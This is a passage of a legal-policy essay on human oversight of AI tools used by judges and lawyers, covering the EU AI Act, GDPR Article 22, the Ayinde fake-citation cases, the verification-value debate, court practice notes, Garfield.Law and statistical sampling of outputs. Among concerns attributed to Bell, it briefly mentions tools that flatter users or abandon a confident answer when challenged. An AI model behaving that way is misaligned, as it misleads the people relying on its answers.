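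These articles give the judge no comparable duties. The court assigns oversight to her, and her duty to decide the case independently comes from national law. If she ignores her training and approves everything, enforcement under the Act targets the court that appointed her as overseer, or the provider whose tool made rubber-stamping easy.

### When the duties apply

Most of the duties for Annex III tools, including Article 14 and the duties of deployers in Articles 26 and 27, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amending regulation, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, postponed them to 2 December 2027. It did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26.

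The Act will apply to tools already on the market by then only if their design later changes significantly. Even without such a change, providers and deployers of tools intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A court could therefore start using a judgment-drafting tool in November 2027 and have more than two and a half years before it had to meet the oversight rules.

The Omnibus did not postpone the right to an explanation in Article 86, which is in a different chapter from the rules it delayed. But the right covers only high-risk tools, and the rules that classify tools as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. The right therefore seems to have little practical effect before then, although a litigant could try to argue otherwise.

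### Whether the Act makes machine-made judgments illegal

In 2024 Vos suggested that machine decisions may be "illegal" under the Act. By August 2026, Vos was saying that Article 14 "does not ban machines advising judges". The two remarks are compatible, since advising a judge is different from deciding the case for her.

The later remark is right. The Act plainly allows for tools that advise judges, because point 8(a) regulates them. Vos also said that the Act makes justice systems high-risk AI systems, which is too broad. Only particular tools are high-risk, and a court can use many others without Article 14 applying.

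The earlier remark is harder to support from the text. Article 5, which lists the AI practices the Act prohibits, does not include automated judgments. Point 8(a) refers to tools that "assist" a judicial authority, so someone could argue that it doesn't cover a machine that replaces the judge. A court would probably use recital 61 to reject that reading, which would leave the riskiest tool subject to the fewest duties.

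If Article 14 applies to a machine that decides cases, somebody must be able to override or reverse its decisions. A tool whose judgments took effect immediately, with no way for anyone to intervene, would probably breach the article. But a court might comply by having one qualified person monitor the machine and step in when something looked wrong. The machine would still be making the decisions, because no human would judge each case.

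Another part of Article 14 supports this reading. For certain tools that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU legislators could therefore have required a human check of every output used in judgments, but they didn't.

So calling machine-made judgments "illegal" is too strong if it refers to the AI Act alone. They may still be unlawful under national constitutions or the right to an independent and impartial tribunal in Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights. In the EU, they may also breach the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

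### When a human signature is not enough

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. A judgment has legal effects, so whether Article 22 applies to a machine-assisted judgment depends mainly on whether it is based "solely" on automated processing.

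The EU's data protection authorities addressed token human involvement in guidelines revised in 2018. Under these guidelines, the human must have the authority and competence to change the decision, consider all the relevant data, and have a real influence on the result. An organisation can't avoid Article 22 by having someone routinely apply whatever the machine produces. The guidelines don't bind courts, but they are much closer than Article 14 to a test of whether a human really decided.

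The Court of Justice went further in its *SCHUFA* judgment (C-634/21) of December 2023. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates scores predicting whether people will repay their debts. A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving her score, and she asked SCHUFA how it had treated her data. SCHUFA described its method only in general terms. It argued that it merely supplied scores and the bank made the decision.

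The Court disagreed and held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court had found that banks refused consumer loans to applicants with poor scores in almost all cases. If only the bank's refusal had counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have owed applicants an explanation of an automated decision, and the bank usually couldn't have explained the score.

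The same reasoning suggests that a machine's recommendation to a court could itself count as the decision if judges nearly always follow it. But SCHUFA and the bank were separate organisations, and the Court of Justice was closing a gap in responsibility between them. That gap may not exist where a court runs its own tool, because the court is responsible for both the recommendation and the judgment. The ruling was also about contracts, and judges, unlike banks, have a duty to decide independently.

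The Court did not say how much a bank must rely on a score for that reliance to count as strong. A bank that follows almevery score may have given up its own judgement, or it may have considered each application and usually agreed. We can't always tell which from how often the bank follows the score.

Article 22 also protects only natural persons. A company that loses a case because a judge signed an unread draft can't rely on it, while a sole trader in the same position could. In criminal cases, a separate EU directive on data protection generally applies instead.

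The Omnibus did not amend Article 22, and it expressly states that the AI Act does not affect the GDPR. In November 2025, the Commission separately proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of circumstances in which organisations may make solely automated decisions. A company could then treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. This would make it easier for businesses to automate decisions, but a decision that a person merely rubber-stamps still wouldn't count as a human decision.

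Vos mentioned in a footnote that Article 22 also applies in the UK. The UK Parliament legislated to replace it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The replacement treats a decision as solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement", and allows more such decisions, with safeguards. Asking whether human involvement was meaningful is a better test than looking for a signature, but a court must still decide how much checking is enough.

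### Approving 1,000 drafts unread

Suppose a judge in an EU country approves 1,000 machine-drafted judgments without reading them. The cases are civil, the parties are individuals, and the high-risk rules are in effect. The table shows how each rule probably applies.

| Rule | Who owes the duty | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, recital 61 | Nobody, since it isn't binding | The judgments are hardly human-driven, but this alone breaches nothing |
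| AI Act, Article 14 | Provider | No breach if the judge could effectively examine and reject each draft |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Court | Arguable breach if the court gave the judge too little support or ignored the provider's instructions |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Court | No breach if the court properly explains the tool's role and the decision to parties who ask |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Court | Probable breach, unless a law authorises automated judgments with safeguards or another exception applies |

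The provider's position would be worse if it had designed the tool for this kind of use. Article 14 requires oversight to address risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as from normal use. If the tool had a button that approved 1,000 judgments at once, rubber-stamping would be easy to foresee.

The case is harder if the judge spends ten minutes reading each draft, sees that it makes sense and signs it without opening the evidence. The decision is less obviously automated, because she has the authority to reject the draft and has given it some thought. But her involvement probably isn't meaningful under the data protection authorities' test, because she hasn't considered all the relevant data.

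Her record might show that she isn't checking. If the tool is wrong in 5 per cent of cases, a judge who examined all 1,000 drafts properly would reject about 50, and one who caught only half the errors would reject about 25. A judge who rejects none almost certainly isn't checking. This evidence disappears as the tool improves. If the tool made one error in 1,000 cases, a careful judge might also reject none, and her record would look the same as that of a judge who read nothing.

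Enforcement is weakest against judges. The Omnibus gave the EU's AI Office exclusive power over some AI systems, but not over those for the administration of justice, which national authorities will supervise. Under Article 74 of the Act, their supervision may not interfere with judges acting in their judicial capacity. The GDPR similarly stops data protection authorities from supervising courts acting in that capacity. These limits protect judicial independence, but they may leave the losing party to prove on appeal that the judge didn't read the file.

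### Tools and users outside the high-risk rules

A judge who uses a general chatbot on her own initiative may fall outside the rules. In the European Commission's draft, a tool is high-risk only if its provider intends it for a listed use, and a general chatbot's provider may not intend it for judges. Under Article 25, someone who changes a tool's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. It is unclear whether a judge does this by pasting a case file into a chatbot. Vos thought it possible, perhaps likely, that some judges would be tempted to use language models outside their official guidance.

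Article 14 also doesn't cover a member of the public who asks a chatbot whether she can challenge an eviction. The chatbot isn't assisting a judicial authority, and the Act doesn't treat someone using AI for a personal, non-professional purpose as a deployer. Article 50 generally requires that people be told they are dealing with a machine, but neither article gives her a right to have a human check the answer.

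Lawyers' tools are usually outside the high-risk rules too, because lawyers act for their clients and not on behalf of the court. The European Commission expressly excludes tools that lawyers use to prepare documents for judges. Whether a tool is covered can depend on who appoints the person using it. If a court appoints a psychologist to report on a child and she uses AI to analyse the case, point 8(a) may cover her tool, but it does not cover the same use by a psychologist whom one parent hires. Point 8(a) can also cover AI that a lawyer uses to help decide a dispute when she sits as an arbitrator.

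A law firm that uses AI in the EU has a duty under Article 4 to support its staff's AI literacy, meaning their ability to use AI with an understanding of its risks. The Omnibus weakened this duty. Firms used to have to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that staff had sufficient AI literacy. Now they must take measures to support the development of that literacy, but under the new text they needn't guarantee any particular level for any individual.

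Even if the solicitor with the lease worked in Dublin, the AI Act would not require her to check the twenty authorities before sending her advice. Article 22 of the GDPR wouldn't protect her client either, because the client is a company, and advice to a company is not normally a decision about it. Her duty to check would come from her contract with the client, the law of negligence and the rules of her profession.

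## The view that lawyers and judges must check everything or not use the tool

One answer to Vos is that nobody has to use these tools. If the solicitor can't afford to check the advice on the lease, she should research the question herself or turn the work down. A judge who can't check a draft judgment should write her own. Professional rules in several countries come close to this position, and Joshua Yuvaraj, a law lecturer at the University of Auckland, has made an economic argument for it.

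### The verification-value paradox

Yuvaraj (2025), in *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI*, starts from two flaws in AI tools. The tools learn patterns in text rather than facts, so nothing in their design ties an answer to what is true. They are also opaque, since the user can't see how the tool got from the question to the answer. Yuvaraj argues that the first flaw makes the second more serious, because users of a tool with no grasp of reality need to see how it reached its answer. Most people can't see how a calculator works either, but they don't need to because it is almost never wrong.

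The next step concerns lawyers rather than machines. Lawyers owe duties of honesty and integrity, and they must not mislead the court. Yuvaraj takes this to mean that they must stand by the accuracy of everything they produce, and so must exhaustively check whatever an AI tool gives them. The value of the tool is then

net value = time saved − time spent checking

His own definition, quoted in Above the Law's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii*, also counts salaries and other costs, and it requires checking for completeness and relevance as well as accuracy. He hypothesizes that the need for checking grows in step with efficiency, often leaving negligible net value. He bases this on the nature of the tools and the duties of lawyers, not on timings of lawyers at work.

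### How much time is left

Suppose the solicitor would need eight hours to research the lease and write the advice by hand: two to search, five to read the twenty authorities and one to write. The tool does all of this in two minutes. If she then reads the authorities herself, she saves about three hours instead of almost eight. If she also repeats the search to find out what the tool missed, she saves only about one hour, the time she would have spent writing, and dealing with a few invented cases could use that up.

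The tool therefore saves her only the work she doesn't have to repeat when checking. This partly answers Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a practitioner's critique, which objected that Yuvaraj had no data showing that cases found by AI take longer to check than cases found in other ways. Reading a real case takes the same time however she found it. The extra work comes from searching for cited cases that turn out not to exist and for relevant cases that the tool left out.

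The critique also claimed that many litigators don't read the cases they cite, and instead rely on publishers' summaries or copy citations from earlier documents. It offered no figures, and a lawyer with over thirty years in practice replied that he had never seen this. If the claim is true, it supports Yuvaraj's calculation. A solicitor who would have read only five of the twenty authorities needs about four and a quarter hours to do the work by hand, so seven hours of checking would take more time than the tool saved her.

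The result is different for other tasks. The figures below are illustrative and ignore the few minutes that the tool itself takes.

| Task | Time by hand | Time for a full check | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortening a letter she wrote herself | 1 hour | 15 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Building a chronology from a file she knows | 3 hours | 1 hour | 2 hours |
| Research in a field she knows well | 8 hours | 5 hours | 3 hours |
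| Research in an unfamiliar field | 8 hours | 7 hours | 1 hour |
| Summarising 200 contracts she hasn't read | 40 hours | 35 hours | 5 hours |

Law Journal Newsletters (2026) distinguishes low-stakes tasks, where checking is light, from core legal work, where it is heavy. But the stakes mainly affect how important a check is, rather than how long it takes. A solicitor who uses AI to shorten her letter about a £20 million dispute can check the result quickly because she knows what she meant. Research in an unfamiliar field takes as long to check for a £1,500 dispute as for a larger one. The paradox is strongest when a lawyer can't recognise a right answer without redoing the work.

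Some uses need very little checking. If a lawyer asks the tool for ten arguments that a landlord might raise and discards eight, she has to research only the two she keeps.

Yuvaraj applies his hypothesis to document review, which seems to be its weakest example. In large cases, lawyers already use software trained on their own decisions to find relevant documents among many thousands. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary describes such software as an accepted part of English litigation. There would be no point in using it if lawyers had to read every document it rejected. Courts therefore already tolerate some machine work that nobody has fully checked, although this software only sorts real documents and can't invent them.

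The claim that checking grows in step with efficiency is also doubtful. A twenty-case advice takes as long to check whether the tool wrote it in an hour or a second. The tool can't save the solicitor more than the eight hours she would have spent, and it already saves nearly all of them. Making it faster would therefore add almost nothing, and only quicker checking can add much more value.

A more accurate tool wouldn't necessarily help either. Yuvaraj cites a study that found false or inaccurate information in 17 to 33 per cent of answers from tools built for lawyers, and newer tools may well do better. But fewer errors don't make a full check much shorter. The paradox therefore depends on whether the law really requires a full check.

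### Ayinde v Haringey

The best-known English authority on the duty to check is the High Court's *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), which dealt with two cases together. In the first, a man wanted the council to house him while it reviewed its decision on his homelessness application. His barrister, who was still in training, cited five cases that did not exist. The council's solicitor wrote to ask for copies, searched for the cases and instructed a barrister to help. Two weeks after his first letter, he wrote again to say that the cases did not exist. The man's lawyers replied that the citations were "cosmetic errors".

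A judge ordered the barrister and the law centre that had instructed her to pay the council £2,000 each. The barrister denied having used AI for her research. The High Court said that she had either included fake cases deliberately or used AI and denied it untruthfully, and that either would be contempt of court. The court decided not to start contempt proceedings, partly because she was very junior and there were open questions about her supervision, but it warned other lawyers not to treat this as a precedent.

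In the second case, a businessman was claiming £89.4 million from a bank and a related company. He did his own legal research, using public AI tools among other sources, and his solicitor relied on it without checking. Of the 45 citations put before the court, 18 were to cases that didn't exist, including a decision attributed to the judge who was reading the papers. Many of the real cases did not support the argument.

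The High Court held that lawyers must check research done with AI against authoritative sources, whether they use it to advise clients or in documents for a court. They must do so even if someone else did the research. Heads of chambers and managing partners must take practical measures to make sure their lawyers comply, and courts will ask in future cases whether they took them. The court also rejected a tribunal's suggestion that users could materially reduce the risk by telling the tool not to answer unless it was sure.

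It listed these powers for dealing with lawyers who breach their duties:

- **Public criticism**, which will rarely be enough on its own when a lawyer has put fake material before a court.
- **Costs orders**, including wasted costs orders against the lawyer personally.
- **Striking out the case**, which hurts the client as well.
- **Referral to the regulator**, which is likely to be appropriate whenever a lawyer files false citations.
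- **Contempt proceedings**, with a maximum of two years in prison. The lawyer must have known that the material was false or lacked an honest belief that it was true, so negligence is not enough.
- **Referral to the police**, for deliberately using false material to interfere with justice. The maximum sentence is life.

A lawyer who honestly trusted a tool and didn't check therefore faces costs and her regulator, but not prison.

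The judgment is strong authority for the duty to check, but a poor test of Vos's argument, because checking was cheap in both cases. Anyone could have searched for the five housing cases on the National Archives' free website in a few minutes. At fifteen minutes each, reading the 45 citations in the claim against the bank would have taken just over eleven hours and cost £2,250 at £200 an hour, in a dispute over £89.4 million. The judgment doesn't explain what a lawyer should do when a full check costs more than the client will pay, though it does indicate that a shortage of money is not much of an excuse. The law centre was an overstretched charity, and the court thought that this arguably made professional standards all the more important.

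### How much checking the rules demand

Even before the High Court decided *Ayinde*, the English guidance for judges required them to check any information an AI tool gave them. The October 2025 version makes no exception for small cases or reliable tools, and it recommends against using AI for legal research or legal analysis. It lists summarising as a potentially useful task, but judges must still read the underlying documents, though a summary can help them find their way around a file they have already read.

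English barristers face similar pressure. In January 2024, the Bar Council told them not to take a language model's output on trust, and warned that misleading a court by accident would still count as incompetent and grossly negligent. The High Court has quoted this guidance. Under their rules of conduct, solicitors remain accountable for work that others do on their behalf.

The code of conduct of the Council of Bars and Law Societies of Europe forbids lawyers from knowingly giving a court false or misleading information. The word "knowingly" leaves a gap, because a lawyer who never looks up a citation doesn't know that it is false. The council's October 2025 guide to generative AI helps to close this gap by treating the checking of output as part of a lawyer's competence.

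The American Bar Association took a more flexible approach in its July 2024 ethics opinion, Formal Opinion 512, which Business Law Today's *ABA Ethics Opinion on Generative AI Offers Useful Framework* describes as useful but not binding. According to LawNext's *In First Ethics Ruling on Gen AI* (2024), the opinion forbids lawyers from relying on a tool's output without "an appropriate degree" of independent verification or review, which depends on the tool and the task. Joseph Hollander's *Competence and the Lawyers Use of GenAI ABA Formal Opinion 512* explains that a lawyer may need to check less if the tool is designed for legal work, if she uses it for a discrete task such as generating ideas, or if experience gives her good reason to rely on the tool. For example, she can compare a tool's summaries of some documents with the originals and, if they are accurate, rely more on the rest of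 its summaries.

Checking a sample weakens the paradox considerably. In the table above, a full check of 200 contract summaries takes 35 hours. If the solicitor can read 20 of the contracts, find no errors and trust the other 180 summaries, the check takes three and a half hours and the tool saves more than 36 hours. But she won't have checked those 180 summaries, and she can't give her own account of what is in the contracts.

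If lawyers must check everything, better tools bring little benefit and Yuvaraj's conclusion survives. Better tools become more valuable if lawyers may check less as reliability rises, but lawyers will then examine less and less of what they sign. The American opinion even allows that lawyers may one day have to use generative AI to do some work competently, as Foley reported with some surprise in *ABA Says Lawyers Must Understand AI*. Lawyers could then no longer avoid the cost of checking by giving up the tool.

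### Bell and the New South Wales courts

Andrew Bell, the Chief Justice of New South Wales, has gone further than the English judiciary in limiting the tools themselves. Bell (2026), in *Corporate responsibility and directors' duties in the era of Artificial Intelligence*, called his approach "relatively conservative". Vos quoted that description three months later when he spoke in Bell's court.

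Vos listed Bell's concerns. Several are about wrong answers: poor or outdated training data, hidden bias, hallucinations, and tools that flatter users or change a confident answer when challenged. Others are about confidentiality and cyber-security, which checking can't fix. If a judge pastes a sealed witness statement into a public chatbot, reading the reply carefully doesn't undo the disclosure. Bell's case for restraint would therefore still hold even if checking took no effort.

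His court's practice note on generative AI, SC Gen 23, took effect in February 2025 and sets different rules for different tasks. Lawyers may use AI to produce chronologies, indexes and summaries of documents. They may also use it for written submissions, but the author must confirm in the document that every authority exists, is accurate and is relevant, and must not rely solely on another AI tool to check this. They may not use it to write affidavits or witness statements, and experts need the court's permission before using it for a report.

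The ban on AI-written witness statements makes sense even to someone who doubts the rest of this view. If a tool makes a witness's uncertain recollection sound certain, the witness may well accept the new version. A lawyer can't check it the way she would look up a case, because nobody has an independent source to compare it with.

*Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) gives some support to the rule against leaving the check to a second tool. It examined how well advanced models detect real citations that don't support the point a lawyer makes with them. It found errors that a reviewer could miss by confirming only that the case existed or by trusting the model's explanation. It also concluded that such tools can save time if they separate the easy citations from the difficult ones, which the practice note allows. But the note doesn't require lawyers to confirm that nothing is missing, which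 is the part of the check that takes the most work.

Bell's guidelines for judges, issued with the practice note, are stricter. Under them, judges should not use generative AI to formulate their reasons, to analyse evidence before giving those reasons, or even to edit a draft judgment. A judge who follows the guidelines never receives a machine's draft, so she can't approve one without checking it.

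### Whether clients would stay

One objection is that clients will leave a profession that insists on checking everything. A client who can get an answer in two minutes for £5 may not wait a week and pay £1,500 for a lawyer to confirm it. In Sydney, Vos warned that lawyers and judges would damage public confidence if they seemed protectionist or self-serving while AI could provide reasonable help. He thought a justice system that did not modernise could become irrelevant.

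Those who want everything checked can reply that a signature nobody can rely on is worth nothing to the client. She already has the tool's answer, so if her solicitor signs it without checking, she has bought the same text again at a higher price. Yuvaraj asks lawyers to imagine the embarrassment if a client who paid top rates discovered that the firm had not checked the AI's work. Courts depend on lawyers' checking even more than clients do, because they can't function if they have to look up every authority a lawyer cites.

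A lawyer's signature on unread work is still worth something, because it gives the client someone to sue and may bring the lawyer's insurance with it. That could be enough for a business that cares only about money. It is worth much less to someone facing eviction, who needs the advice to be right the first time.

The reply also works better for clients who can afford a lawyer than for those who can't. A strict rule for lawyers can reduce the amount of checking that the public gets. Suppose 100 tenants need advice. A chatbot is wrong for 20 per cent of the tenants who use it, a solicitor who partly checks its work for 10 per cent, and a solicitor who checks everything for 4 per cent. If the rules permit only full checking, 20 tenants can pay for it and 80 use the chatbot, so about 17 of the 100 get bad advice. If the rules also permit partial checking at a lower price, and 60 tenants choose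 it while 40 use the chatbot, 14 get bad advice. These figures are invented, and different ones could reverse the result.

This objection is much weaker for courts, because they don't compete on price. A strict rule there would cause delays and cost public money.

### A duty and a forecast

Vos's first rule for using AI requires a human check, so the view that lawyers must check everything does not refute him. He and Yuvaraj also agree that checking is expensive. But Vos expects people to go on using the tool without checking it, while Yuvaraj thinks they should keep checking, even if that means giving up the tool.

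Yuvaraj's conclusion is mainly about what lawyers ought to do. He has written that the real issue is what kind of people we want lawyers to be, and that they should be committed to the truth and put serving others first. On this view, a lawyer who skips a check because it costs too much has failed in her duty, however many of her competitors do the same. That may be right, but we can't infer from it how many lawyers will skip the check.

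His paradox could even strengthen the forecast, because the longer a full check takes, the greater the temptation to skip it that Yuvaraj is asking lawyers to resist. If the check takes seven of the eight hours that a tool saves, a solicitor who skips it gains seven hours, but she would gain only one if it took an hour. Sanctions can offset that temptation, but those in *Ayinde* followed from invented cases, which an opponent can expose with a search. A solicitor who confirms that her authorities exist but never looks for any the tool missed is much less likely to be caught.

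The view is a stronger objection to the forecast about judges. The judge in Vos's example can approve 1,000 machine recommendations only if somebody gives them to her. New South Wales has told its judges not to let AI shape their reasons, and it can keep that rule for as long as the public and the government accept the speed of human judges. The rule is hard to enforce because a judge could consult a chatbot in private, but a judge who breaks it in one case is very different from a court system that gives its judges 1,000 drafts to approve by a deadline.

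## The view that the system should be checked instead of each output

The people who approve, test and monitor an AI tool could be accountable for it, so that accountability would no longer depend on a human reviewing every answer. People already rely every day on things that nobody has checked individually. A pharmacist doesn't test each tablet before handing it over, because the manufacturer tests samples from each batch and a regulator has approved the process. Yuvaraj, by contrast, wants lawyers to check every answer or do without the tool.

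If checking the system worked, it would remove most of the work that worries Vos. At two hours each, checking 10,000 machine-drafted decisions takes 20,000 hours, while checking 300 of them takes 600. But the accountable person could no longer explain why a particular tenant lost, only why she trusted the tool.

### Blaming the reviewer

The best-known argument for moving responsibility upwards is about government algorithms in general. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 policies, including laws, bills and guidance documents, that rely on a human to oversee an algorithm's decisions. It concludes that people mostly can't do what these policies expect.

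One of Green's reasons is that judging the quality of a prediction is harder than making one. A government usually adopts an algorithm because it predicts something better than its staff do, and then asks the same staff to catch the algorithm's mistakes. Green argues that this gives them a harder job than they had before.

Green also thinks that ineffective oversight is worse than useless, because it reassures the public and shifts the blame. In Detroit, police wrongly arrested a man after a facial recognition system matched him to a suspect. The companies behind the system blamed the people who had used it, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green accepts that the officers should have investigated more thoroughly, but he holds the chief and the companies mainly responsible because they, not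 the officers, chose to use such a system.

Most of Green's evidence comes from risk scores and similar predictions, and it may not transfer fully to legal work. A judge can look up a case cited in a draft judgment, but has no such way to check a prediction that a defendant will reoffend. Risk scores are more like the tools Vos had in mind, which recommend an outcome and may do so as well as the judge could.

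Green's alternative, which he calls institutional oversight, has two stages. First, a public body that wants to use an algorithm for high-stakes decisions must justify this in writing. If it plans to rely on human reviewers, it must show evidence that they improve the decisions. Second, it must publish the justification and wait to use the algorithm until the public has had a chance to review it and has approved it through a democratic process. If an algorithm is so unreliable that people must keep correcting it, Green wants the body to improve it or give it up.

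Green's proposal is strict. A court that planned to give a judge one week to review 1,000 drafts would first have to produce evidence that judges working at that speed catch the errors. It almost certainly couldn't, so the judge would never receive the drafts. Green also doesn't want to leave decisions to algorithms alone, and he would not let a court drop human review just because it had tested its tool.

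### What judges would do instead

The EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2025), notes that humans can exercise judgement when developers design a system, while it runs, or in audits of past decisions. The EDPS also warns against adding a human to deflect accountability for the system's decisions. Courts could therefore involve judges without having them approve each output.

Banks (2026), in *Judges-in-the-loop*, considered whether the judges who use a high-risk tool should also oversee it under the AI Act. She looked at the skills, motivations and biases they would bring to the task, and found it too big for them to do alone. She proposes that judges still take part in oversight, but in a different way, which she argues would satisfy the Act and would protect judicial values and fundamental rights more reliably.

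A second article, *From human-in-the-loop to institutional oversight of judicial decision support systems* (2026), proposes dedicated oversight bodies. It argues that judges may not fully control the tools they use and so shouldn't bear sole responsibility for them. For example, a judge on such a body could define what counts as a serious error, exclude some types of case, check a sample of drafts against the evidence and suspend the tool if too many were wrong. She would have time to do this properly because she wouldn't also be deciding the cases.

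An oversight body could also help courts treat litigants more consistently. AlgoSoc's *Operationalising human oversight of AI-supported judicial decision-making*, which describes a doctoral project at Amsterdam and Tilburg, raises the possibility that judges will oversee the same tool in different ways. If one judge rejects a fifth of a tool's drafts and her colleague rejects none, the result may depend on which judge gets the case. A shared standard set by the body would reduce this problem but could also put pressure on judges who disagree with it, so it matters who appoints the body.

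The Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, has endorsed much of this machinery without giving up the review of each output. In December 2025 its commission on the efficiency of justice adopted CEPEJ's *Guidelines on the use of generative artificial intelligence for courts* (2025). They recommend introducing the tools in phases:

- **Preparation.** Courts audit their readiness, train staff and set up oversight committees.
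- **Administrative work.** The tools extract names and dates from documents, for instance, or answer simple questions about procedure.
- **Routine drafting and analysis.** Courts compare work done with and without the tool, and test for bias in decisions.
- **Support for judges.** The tools suggest case law and summarise appeals, and eventually propose drafts in highly standardised procedures. Each step needs its own approval, good results from the earlier phases and a plan for going back.

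The guidelines would confine pilots to matters in which all the evidence is in documents, such as small claims and standard fines. They also recommend that the State remain liable for any damage the tools cause. But even in the last phase, a human must approve every output, and judges should "thoroughly review" all AI-generated material before using it in a decision.

So courts that follow the guidelines will check both the system and each output. In theory this is the safest arrangement, and it makes sense while the tools are new. But it doesn't answer Vos's point, because a judge who must thoroughly review every output saves no time, even if a committee has also tested the tool. The CEPEJ's combination of checks would help most if the tests kept bad tools from reaching judges at all.

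The guidelines also make a tool slightly harder to monitor. To protect judges' independence, they let judges depart from an AI recommendation without specifically justifying it. This is sensible, since a judge who must explain every disagreement in writing will be tempted to agree. But rejected drafts are one of the easiest sources of information about a tool's errors, and an oversight committee learns much less from a rejection without a reason. A court could ask for reasons in a sample of cases, whether or not the judge accepted the draft, so that disagreeing wouldn't create extra work.

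Checking the system also requires someone to test it and let outsiders see the tests. A British evidence review, the Nuffield Foundation's *Artificial intelligence & justice* (2026), mapped 45 AI and data tools in use or in development in administrative, civil and family justice. It found publicly available evaluations for only a small minority. Some of the others may have been tested privately, but litigants can't hold anyone to account for tests they can't see.

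### Garfield.Law

Garfield.Law, a small English law firm, has come close to trying this approach. It uses a large language model to help businesses recover unpaid debts, and the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) authorised it in 2025. Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm* reports that the firm started with debts of up to £10,000 in the small claims court, and that other law firms can offer the service under their own names. The Law Gazette reported that prices began at £2 for a "polite chaser" letter.

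Approval took eight months. Philip Young, the commercial litigator who co-founded the firm, told the Law Gazette that the SRA had given him "a grilling". The SRA barred the system from taking any step the client hadn't approved and, because of the risk of hallucination, from proposing case law. It also required closer supervision just after launch. Garfield said it would not advise on the merits of a case, according to The Global Legal Post's *Legal regulator approves first AI-driven law firm*.

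These limits remove much of what makes legal work expensive to check. A letter demanding payment depends mainly on who owes how much, since when and under which invoice. The client knows these facts, so she can check them herself when she approves the letter. She is less able to tell whether the letter claims the right rate of interest, and she may approve it without reading it closely, as a judge might.

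Young is the named person who answers for all this. He told Legal IT Insider (*UK regulator gives green light to tech-only law firm Garfield.Law*) that he was the firm's compliance officer for both legal practice and finance, and the SRA's *Register of licensed bodies (ABS)* lists him as head of both. The SRA holds the firm's named solicitors responsible for every output and for anything that goes wrong, and requires the firm to carry insurance.

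Young said he was checking everything before it went out, but would move "over time" to "risk-based sampling". The reason is clearly cost. If a solicitor charging £200 an hour takes five minutes to check a letter, the check costs nearly £17, more than eight times the letter's £2 price. Checking one letter in 20 would reduce the cost to about 83p per letter.

The Law Society of Scotland's *Authorising the algorithm*, a commentary on the decision to authorise Garfield, described it as a system built around law rather than lawyers. That description fits the plan to check samples better than it fits the launch, when a lawyer read every letter. It is unclear whether Young has started sampling, how large the samples are or what error rate he found while he was checking everything. The error rate would be the most useful of these to know, because it would show whether switching to sampling is justified.

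When the SRA approved Garfield, the SRA's chief executive called the risks of an AI-driven firm novel and promised to monitor the model closely. The SRA has since authorised another AI-enabled firm, LawFairy. The IBA's *Future of law* reported a spokesperson's statement that LawFairy had gone through the same process as any other firm. This suggests that the regulator approves a firm and the people who run it, rather than certifying its software. If so, a firm could replace its language model without a new authorisation, and people like Young would have to test the replacement.

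Garfield avoids the problem that Green found in Detroit. Young helped create the system, chose to sell it and decides how much checking it gets, so he can't easily blame a junior employee for its errors. But he also profits from checking less, and the SRA, the main outside control, doesn't read the letters.

### What a clean sample shows

Suppose Young checks 300 letters, chosen at random, and finds nothing wrong. This doesn't prove that the system never makes mistakes. If the true error rate is p, the chance that n randomly chosen outputs are all correct is

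(1 − p)ⁿ

If 1 per cent of the letters are wrong, the chance that a random sample of 300 contains no errors is 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times, or about 4.9 per cent. The chance is even smaller at higher error rates. A clean sample of 300 therefore supports the claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that the error rate is below about 1 per cent. For any sample with no errors, dividing three by the number of outputs checked gives the approximate upper limit.

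| Outputs checked, all correct | Upper limit on the error rate (95% confidence) | Errors this would allow in the next 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | about 1,400 |
| 100 | 3% | about 300 |
| 300 | 1% | about 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | about 10 |

These are upper limits, and the real number of errors could be much lower, or zero. One mistake among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6 per cent.

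A national court service can check a sample that may be too large for one judge. In her 40-hour week, the judge with 1,000 drafts could properly examine 20 of them. If 50 of the 1,000 were wrong, she would find no errors in her 20 more than a third of the time. Sampling therefore works much better when an oversight body does it for many courts at once.

The calculation also depends on the checker recognising every error in the sample. If she catches only half of them, finding none in a sample of 300 is consistent with an error rate of about 2 per cent, or 200 errors in 10,000. This is a reason to check the sample in depth, including a fresh search for authorities that the tool left out. Few organisations could check every output this thoroughly, but many could do so for 300, and this can reveal missing cases that a quick look at every output would not.

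Rare errors are much harder to rule out. To show that a tool makes a certain kind of mistake in fewer than one in 10,000 decisions, a checker would need to review about 30,000 decisions and find no such mistake. This difficulty may not matter for a chaser letter, but it does if the mistake would make a family homeless.

A low average error rate can also hide a high error rate for a small group. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 tenants have an unusual kind of tenancy, and the tool gets half of their cases wrong but makes no other mistakes. The overall error rate is only 0.5 per cent. A random sample of 300 cases would include about three of these tenants, and there is more than a one in five chance that it would contain no errors. The court could then truthfully report that the tool had passed the test, even though it gets half of these tenants' cases wrong.

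Risk-based sampling can help with this. If the court knows which tenancies are unusual, it can check all 100 of those cases and fewer of the others. But the cases that go wrong may be unusual in a way nobody has thought of. If the court weights its sample towards risky cases, it also has to adjust for that weighting when it estimates the overall error rate.

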